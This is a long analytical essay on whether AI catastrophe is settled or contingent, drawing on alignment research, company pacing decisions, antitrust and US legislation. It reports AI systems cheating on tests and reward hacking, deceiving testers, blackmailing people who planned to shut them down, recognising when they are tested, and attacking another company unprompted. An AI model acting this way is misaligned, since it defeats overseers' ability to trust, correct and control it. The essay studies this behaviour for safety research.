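The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Companies now sell agents that plan and act with little supervision, so a reader in 2026 might reasonably set the first two conditions to 100%. That change alone would raise the product to about 10%.

The estimated chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how an argument combines its steps, even when the probability of each step stays the same. Suppose there are six independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. If catastrophe requires all six to go badly, its chance is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If success requires all six to go well, the chance of catastrophe is about 98.4%.

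This assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that half of all possible civilizations are capable and get each step right 90% of the time, while the incapable half do so 10% of the time. Someone who does not know which kind we are should still give each step a 50% chance of success, but success at one step is now evidence of success at the others. The table gives the chance of catastrophe.

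| How the steps are related | Catastrophe needs six bad steps | Success needs six good steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Linked through capability | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 50% |

Both writers knew about this problem. Carlsmith warned that people may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He added that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. Soares agreed that his obstacles were correlated and that the chance of survival must therefore be higher than the product of the separate chances. He thought the correlation came mostly from humanity's general incompetence, and pointed to the US government's handling of COVID-19. He said his confidence would collapse if humanity were about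 to become much more competent about AGI than about everything else.

The structures also differ in which outcome can be overdetermined. Suppose the 90% and 10% are physical chances. If success needs six good steps, an incapable civilization succeeds in one branch in a million, so its failure is overdetermined. But a capable one succeeds in only 53% of branches, because any of the six steps can fail. To succeed in 99% of branches, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time. If catastrophe instead needs six bad steps, success is overdetermined for the capable civilization, and the incapable one still escapes in 47% of branches. Someone who accepts Soares's list should therefore find it much easier to believe that failure is settled than that success is.

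Soares's list is probably too strict. He conceded that the items trade off against one another, so that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries. A reader called titotal also noticed that he had left out the premise that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith doubted this premise. Even if AIs had already done a trillion dollars of damage, he gave people a 60% chance of stopping them before they took over completely, and he expected earlier incidents to bring recalls, laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents held back nuclear power. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied to titotal that human intelligence is easy to surpass. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 72 hours of play against itself to outdo 2,500 years of human thought about Go. But a game of Go can be replayed millions of times without losing anything, whereas an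 AI trying to take over a country has to deal with factories, armies and other AIs. Someone who thought alignment had a 90% chance of going wrong, but shared Carlsmith's 40% estimate that people would then fail to stop the AIs, would put the chance of takeover at 36%.

### Alignment by default

Optimists think we can already handle the technical difficulty comfortably. Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, argues that language models learn what people consider good and bad during pretraining, and that a little further training pushes them into a "basin" of good behaviour. An aligned model can help to supervise the next one, which should fall into the same basin. If this is right, success is overdetermined, like the marble's resting place at the bottom of the bowl, because the process corrects small deviations.

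Garriga-Alonso's evidence is the behaviour of real models. In one test, an AI stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The rate of misbehaviour fell to almost 0% when its instructions clearly discouraged such trades and rose to almost 100% when they clearly encouraged them. He takes this to mean that the model was trying to do what its employers wanted. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that monitored its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also notes that models write out their reasoning before they act, and that nobody had yet seen them use it to plan a takeover.

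Commenters objected that the models were less honest than this. One cited Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt told it to report such tasks instead. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document and got invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. Others thought these were ordinary mistakes and "lying" was the wrong word.

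The more serious objection is that good behaviour in models that people can check is weak evidence about models that people cannot check. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, and would expect to succeed if the only task were to train away faults that testers can see. But the misaligned models so far have been easy to catch, partly because their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the work was still "on easy mode", since people could read and understand the models' output. He hopes to avoid the hardest part by building an AI that matches people at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest.

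The evidence has changed some people's estimates substantially. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He was assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, alignment is much less likely to be at the hardest end of the plausible range than it seemed in 2022, and the outcome could be overdetermined, as Soares claims, but in the direction he thought unlikely.

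### How often effort decides

A view between the two camps is that alignment is hard but possible, so the outcome depends on how much work people do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can align very powerful AI. Anthropic did not say how likely each scenario is. Hubinger uses a similar scale drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment may be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo Moon landings, or the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science. He thinks there is not yet much evidence against the Apollo level.

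The outcome is overdetermined only if intermediate cases, in which the amount of effort decides the result, are rare. Suppose that alignment takes somewhere between 100 and 100 million years of skilled work, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that humanity is on course to do 100,000 years of it. If accidents can halve or double that amount, they can change the result for only 10% of the possible difficulties. If politics can multiply or divide it by thirty, it can change the result for about half of them.

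These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt (2025) has published estimates that allow the same test. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* compares five levels of commitment to safety. It puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan, which needs strong political will, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. Suppose each possible level of difficulty leads to a definite result under each plan, and a more ambitious plan never makes things worse. Then humanity fails in 7% of cases and succeeds in 25% whatever it does, and in the remaining 68% the outcome depends on how much effort it makes. On these estimates, technical difficulty settles the outcome by itself in only about a third of cases.

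This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks effort is pointless, but a weaker one to Soares, who was mostly asking about chance. A chance event such as a thunderstorm does not turn a world that ignores AI safety into one that prioritizes it. If political will is stable across branches, most branches will follow the same plan and have the same outcome. Greenblatt's figures therefore show that the outcome depends on more than computer science, but not that small events could change it.

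There is also reason to expect humanity's efforts to end up close to what is needed, because companies work on a fault until it seems tolerable and then turn to something else, particularly if a rival is close behind. A company that does this never builds up a large margin, so an unlucky month might matter even if the range of difficulty was originally wide. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

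### Whether small changes in training change the model

The argument so far depends on how hard alignment is as a single, general problem. But alignment also succeeds or fails in a particular training run, and a run contains many random choices and many lines of text that somebody could have written differently. If small changes like these produce very different models, the outcome might be contingent however hard the general problem is.

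Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, described two ways training might work. With high path dependence, training runs that start almost alike can produce very different models, because what a network learns early affects what it can easily learn later. With low path dependence, similar runs all produce the same model, roughly the simplest one that fits the data. For example, a network trained only on blue squares and red circles could learn to sort them by colour or by shape. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different results for a red square. With low path dependence, similar runs would all learn the same one of these two rules.

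The evidence on path dependence was mixed in 2022. Researchers had trained many copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same examples, and found that the copies did equally well on some new tests and very differently on others. But networks trained on arithmetic could perform poorly for a long time and then learn exactly the right method, whatever they had done before. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

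Later experiments tested this on misalignment itself. Many use fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. If the examples show an assistant secretly writing insecure code, the model may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although no example mentions either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that misalignment can arise in its own training environments through reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this broader misalignment fell substantially when the training prompt said that such hacking was allowed. The usual explanation is that a model learns to see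 itself as bad if it cheats against instructions, but not if it cheats with permission.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, examined how much the wording of a training instruction matters. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and added one short instruction to every training example. When the instruction described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the fine-tuned model showed almost no emergent misalignment once the instruction was removed. An instruction saying that the code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a very similar one saying only that users often asked for code did not.

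So a sentence in a prompt can decide whether a model turns out broadly misaligned. But people may choose to include that sentence in most possible histories. Dubiński and colleagues credit three groups with work on this technique in 2025. The field is small, so the groups may not have been independent, but if any one of them had not found the technique, somebody else probably would have soon.

A better test of chance is to repeat a run with nothing changed except the random seed, a number that fixes details such as the order of the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues did this with a training set that makes a model take on the persona of Hitler when a question comes in a particular format. They added an instruction meant to prevent this and trained ten copies. When tested without any instruction, only one copy took on the persona. The other nine still differed unexpectedly when told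 to be funny while role-playing. Some never said they were Hitler, and others said so up to 90% of the time.

Other results point towards low path dependence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets how strongly a model changes at each stage of training, and found no meaningful difference in where the model ended up. How misaligned it became depended mostly on how well it had learned the bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that researchers can predict before training where the misalignment will appear. In all twelve settings, the misbehaviour was weaker on test questions that lay further from the training examples, as measured inside the original model.

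Training thus looks much like the evolution experiments, in which populations changed in similar general ways but differed in detail. The average level of misalignment after a given kind of training is fairly predictable, but how one copy reacts to one unusual prompt may depend on chance. But all the training experiments started from finished models, so they don't show how much two complete runs from scratch would differ.

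### Cheating that spreads between agents

Small events can also change what a model does after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

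One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Rejecting cheats helped only partly, since 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated when an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat. The models were not retrained at any point, so the agents were reacting to what they saw.

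This resembles the music experiment, where early downloads led to later ones, because one agent's cheating could apparently corrupt a whole team. But cheating was common even before agents had any to copy. When Vaid told teams that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. If agents cheat independently at that rate, at least one will cheat in about 80% of teams of four and more than 99% of teams of sixteen. In a large team, the instructions and the choice of model therefore largely determine whether any agent cheats, though chance determines which one does so first.

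The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Difficulty writing the cheat probably does not explain this, since the model correctly identified the fault every time. Its resistance to cheating predated the experiment.

Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it carried no label. In an experiment with one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission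 was labelled as accepted, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. To have a lasting effect on the transition, the cheating would have to do permanent damage before anyone noticed it, or end up in the data companies use to train later models.

### Whether companies can correct a bad run

Chance can have a large effect on a single training run but hardly any on the models a company releases, if the company finds and discards the bad ones, as a factory does with faulty parts.

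Leike gives several examples of such correction. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived testers at record rates, but Anthropic removed most of this deception before release. Many models from early 2025 were willing to blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Anthropic added some training examples and prompts aimed at this behaviour, which almost disappeared from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The company also found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognizing when it was being tested.

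How well retraining works depends on the tests and on whether misalignment comes from accidents or from the training method itself. Suppose that accidents make 30% of training runs misaligned, and that the company retrains until a model passes a test that catches 90% of misaligned models. Of every 100 runs, 70 produce aligned models and 3 produce misaligned models that pass, so about 4% of the approved models are misaligned instead of 30%. If the method itself produces misaligned models 99% of the time, the same test leaves about 91% of the approved models misaligned.

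Running the training again does not fix misalignment that the test cannot detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On ordinary test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as computer code, 22% were. Training on harmless examples afterwards lowered the rate a great deal, but even 10,000 of them did not eliminate the problem. A developer who used only the ordinary questions would have approved these models. Retraining would have produced more models with the same hidden fault, because the fault came from the data. A failure like that would happen in nearly every way the transition could unfold.

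Accidents in training could still decide the outcome if good tests fail to catch them in a system powerful enough to take over, because nobody could then retrain it. If there were only one such system, with a 4% chance of being misaligned, success would be fairly stable. If companies released ten, each with an independent 4% chance, at least one would be misaligned in about a third of possible futures.

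## The argument that competition and civilizational competence settle the outcome

Humanity could fail at alignment by not taking enough time, even if the problem is solvable. Two claims, if both true, would make such a failure overdetermined. The first, the replacement argument, is that when one developer slows down, another takes its place, so restraint by a single company changes who builds dangerous AI and when, but not the outcome. Only restraint by every developer would then help. The second, the argument from competence, is that a society's ability to restrain a whole industry depends on lasting traits of its institutions, which accidents hardly change.

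Neither claim settles the outcome by itself. Even if companies replace one another, capable governments can stop the race with a law or treaty. If governments are incompetent, a leading company with no close rival might still take the time it needs.

### When one company stops

MacAskill guessed that if one group of hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, another would have killed them later. Many people in the AI industry see their own position similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks (quoted in Stephen Downes, 2026).

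The leading companies are close enough together to make this plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months.

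These gaps limit how much a company can delay dangerous AI by dropping out. Suppose three American companies are due to build it after 24, 27 and 30 months, and a Chinese company after 36. If the leader stops for good, dangerous AI arrives after 27 months instead of 24. If the top two stop, it arrives after 30. Even if all three stop, it arrives only a year later than it would have otherwise.

The real delay could be longer, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If losing that help made the Chinese company's work take a third longer, 48 months instead of 36, the delay would double to two years. But staff and customers who leave a company that has stopped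 can join its rivals and speed them up.

Replacing the leader also leaves the outcome unchanged only if the new leader is about as likely to succeed as the old one. Suppose the leader would align its system in 30% of branches and the runner-up in 20%. If the leader withdraws, the share of branches that survive falls by ten percentage points. AI companies often give a version of this argument as their reason for staying in the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that declining to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. Any company can believe that its replacement would be worse, but the least careful company is wrong to believe this because any replacement would be more careful.

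### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because rivals are so close behind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The announcement may not have been the reason, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

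A day later, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The Project uses a computer model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The forecasters run the model with and without a given measure and compare when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Because they are unsure about many of the inputs, they do this over a wide range of assumptions and report the middle result.

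Six weeks shrinks to a few days because Anthropic has postponed only one step. Its researchers can go on experimenting with the models they already have, and can build whatever they discover into the January training run. What they lose is mainly six weeks of help from the new model. If research goes about 6% slower without it, the loss is

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The 6% is an illustrative figure that happens to fit the Project's result.

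A repeated delay has a larger effect, because each new model starts helping with research later, which delays the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the Project's model to extend the estimates to superintelligence.

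| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed waiting period would add far less time than that.

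The estimate of two to three days covers only the direct effect on research, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low even for that. It leaves out how other people respond. A rival might copy the delay, or Congress might find it easier to require something that one company has already done. If the announcement raises the chance of a law requiring a 90-day waiting period by five percentage points, and such a law is worth five months, the announcement gains 7.5 days on average, about three times its direct effect. But a rival could also see the six weeks as a chance to take the lead and speed up its work.

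How much a delay matters depends on how close alignment research is to finishing in time. In the earlier example with two dates, the solution to alignment arrived ten years after dangerous AI on average, and about 8% of branches succeeded. Delaying dangerous AI by three days in every branch, without delaying the solution, would make about one more branch in 6,000 succeed. A five-month delay would make about one more in 110 succeed. The replacement argument is therefore right that one company's restraint mostly changes dates, but if enough companies hold back, the delay can change the outcome.

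### Whether rivals could agree

Whether several companies would slow down together depends on what each of them wants. If two companies choosing between slowing down and racing face a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did, and neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless somebody enforces it.

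In an assurance game, each company most wants both companies to hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will race. The table gives one company's payoffs.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks that its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it should slow down too when

4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

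which is true when *p* is more than 1/2. The game has two stable results, one in which both slow down and one in which both race. In a prisoner's dilemma the race is overdetermined. In an assurance game it may be contingent, because a leaked memo or a friendly phone call could move both companies' expectations across the threshold.

If restraint is worthwhile only when every rival joins in, and rivals decide independently, a company also needs more confidence in each rival as their number grows. It must be at least 84% confident that each will join in if it has four rivals, and about 97% confident if it has twenty.

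Public statements suggest an assurance game. When Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. But agreeing in public doesn't bind anyone to slow down, and Jensen Huang had already dissented two days before the essay. His company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips used for AI and earns more the faster its customers race.

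The argument that agreement is feasible rests on how few organizations are involved. A handful of companies can train the strongest models. Most of them depend on Nvidia's chip designs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few governments have authority over all these companies. According to Parekh, the United States took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A government that can do that can probably also slow training, although training is easier to hide than sales.

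Chips can get past controls, however. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed, and he said he had not known of any diversion. Agreement with China also matters more the longer a slowdown has to last. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project has proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and no single country could do that alone.

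Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution, which he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could well work when the staff a practice attracts are worth more to a company than the practice costs. Slowing down is different, since a company that does so may lose its lead. Amodei admits that a company has the most influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

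In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes the danger worse but does not think companies should police themselves. He argues that regulation shapes what is profitable. If so, a capable government could change the incentives that companies have to take as given.

### The antitrust suit

American competition law makes private agreement harder. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argued that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. As evidence, they cited the replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' statement from July.

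The plaintiffs object only to companies deciding jointly to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, companies may only slow down independently, which is useless if the replacement argument is correct. In an assurance game, companies also need to talk to one another to build confidence. The lawsuit could lead their lawyers to forbid such talks, even if the companies eventually win.

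The four companies have a vast number of customers, any of whom could have found a lawyer and sued. So the obstacle is fairly stable, even though the lawsuit is a single event.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies could begin without one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

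Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the authorities to issue guidance. One cited the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, and the expert concluded that regulators should not weigh safety against harm to competition. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

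None of this prevents a government from ordering every company to slow down. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. The suit therefore shifts the burden from companies to governments.

### Two unknowns

Soares said in the 2024 exchange that he did not know how far argument can move the public, or how sensibly governments would respond if it did. Legal restraint probably requires both public persuasion and a sensible government response. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of sensible restraint is 25%. But this figure may only reflect our uncertainty. The government response would differ between possible histories only if it depended on something like a close vote or an official's illness, rather than on settled habits.

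A poll by the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. Experience may have persuaded them more than argument did. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If he is right, some incident of this kind was likely in nearly every branch, though its date and victim would vary. How governments respond is harder to judge, and both sides cite earlier dangers as precedents.

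### COVID-19

Soares's main evidence for general incompetence was the American government's handling of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years. Despite this obvious warning, governments were slow to pay for precautions against the next pandemic, and the United States kept funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous until an executive order restricted them in May 2025. A pessimist can reasonably doubt that a smaller accident with AI would produce a faster response.

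The same government also paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Regulators authorized the first of them eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine. This is only modestly reassuring about AI, because governments proved good at speeding up a technology, and slowing AI down would mean restraining people who want to continue.

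COVID-19 death rates also differed greatly between countries. About 900 people died of the disease in South Korea in 2020, and about 350,000 in the United States, which has roughly six times the population. This difference may not reflect a stable difference in competence, since experts did not predict it. The Global Health Security Index, which rated countries' readiness for epidemics in 2019, ranked the United States first.

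South Korea's success against COVID-19 owed much to an accident. In 2015 a traveller returned from the Middle East with MERS, a related disease, causing an outbreak that killed 38 people. The government handled the outbreak badly, and afterwards changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. If the traveller had stayed at home, the old rules might still have been in force when COVID-19 arrived. Competence can therefore depend on small events, if they happen early enough for institutions to learn from them. South Korea had five years between MERS and COVID-19, but there may be less time between a minor AI disaster and a fatal one.

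### The ozone layer

Optimists prefer the example of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

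The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, to keep those countries from taking over the production that members gave up. A factory that moved to one of them would lose most of its customers. A comparable agreement on AI might deny advanced chips to any country that refused to join.

The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. In 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate reached opposite conclusions within ten years, though neither vote was close enough for a storm or illness on the day to have changed the result.

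The difference lay mostly in the problems. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels powered nearly everything. A society may handle one kind of restraint well and another badly, so it is risky to infer a single level of competence from COVID-19 or from ozone. This variation does not make the outcome contingent, because the costs of restraint can be as stable as the habits of a legislature.

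AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect. Its makers expect it to transform the economy, and nobody sells a safe substitute for a more capable model. Compliance is also harder to check. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was still producing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China, but air samples can't reveal a secret training run. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies would partly solve this problem, but only where governments let the evaluators in.

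Luck in the chemistry also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought the world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere during the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause. A civilization with the same institutions could have failed only because the danger arrived sooner.

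### State laws

American states have acted on AI before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time.

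Three such laws in about a year suggest a more stable cause than one lucky vote. But the laws are not independent of one another, because Democrats control all three states and legislators copy one another. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California applies its law will affect AI policy nationally and abroad. If California had passed nothing, New York and Illinois might have waited.

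In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 exactly one year later. One person's decision therefore stopped the stricter bill. But in most of the ways events could have unfolded from that summer, the same companies would have lobbied the same governor, so he might have vetoed it in nearly all of them.

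The states' freedom to legislate was less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Neither count measures how close the decision on AI was. The House was voting on a huge tax and spending package, and AI was a minor part of it. In the Senate, the outcome was very uncertain until a compromise that would have kept a shorter ban collapsed only hours before the vote.

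All three state laws deal mainly with transparency and incident reporting, and none limits how fast a company may improve its models. They are good evidence that some states will regulate AI in most possible histories, but weak evidence that any government will slow its development.

### Congress

Congress changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In early September, while reports of rogue AI agents were multiplying, the Senate was in recess and its members were focused on other matters, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). Committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

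*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that had been made by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although Congress had come close to doing that the year before.

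| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organizations check models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies, and a federal agency can limit how fast capabilities grow |

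Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the race, since it would let the government set the same speed limit for every American company. A company that obeyed would not lose ground to an American rival, and it would not need a private agreement that might break antitrust law.

The institutions of Congress were the same in December as in September, so stable traits cannot explain the change by themselves. The summer's incidents and the November midterms probably contributed. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

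Trump's position has been hard to predict. In September he rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. By the end of November the White House had issued an accord on superintelligence that favoured outside evaluators, and had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. It then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect codify the administration's existing approach to model releases.

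The executive branch can thus act faster than Congress, but what it does depends more on who is in office. A law would be a more stable restraint, if it came in time, because laws usually outlast the people who passed them, while a president can drop a policy as quickly as he adopted it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, a few weeks before a new president took over enforcing them.

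## The argument that a few decisions settle the outcome

Competition and institutions affect AI only through what people decide, and at some moments very few people may have a say. On the view opposed to Soares's, small events can therefore determine the whole outcome. For this argument to hold, three things must be true of the same decision. Power over the most advanced AI has to be concentrated, so that a handful of people choose whether to train, release or halt a system. The decision has to be close enough that an illness or a chance conversation could reverse it. And its effects have to persist as rivals and successors adjust.

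### Who can halt a company

Concentrating a decision in a few people matters because accidents cancel out less in a small group than in a large one. Suppose that each voter independently has a 40% chance of favouring a halt, and that the majority wins. A single decision-maker then orders a halt in 40% of cases, a board of seven in 29%, a body of 101 in about 2%, and a body of 1,001 in about one in 12 billion. Real directors are less independent, since they may all have read the same briefing and fear the same rival.

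Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, shows how small the group of decision-makers can be. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

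Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A global health executive, the head of a security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist fill four of the trust's five seats. So four founders control the shareholder vote if they agree, and three trustees can choose most of the board if the trust decides by majority.

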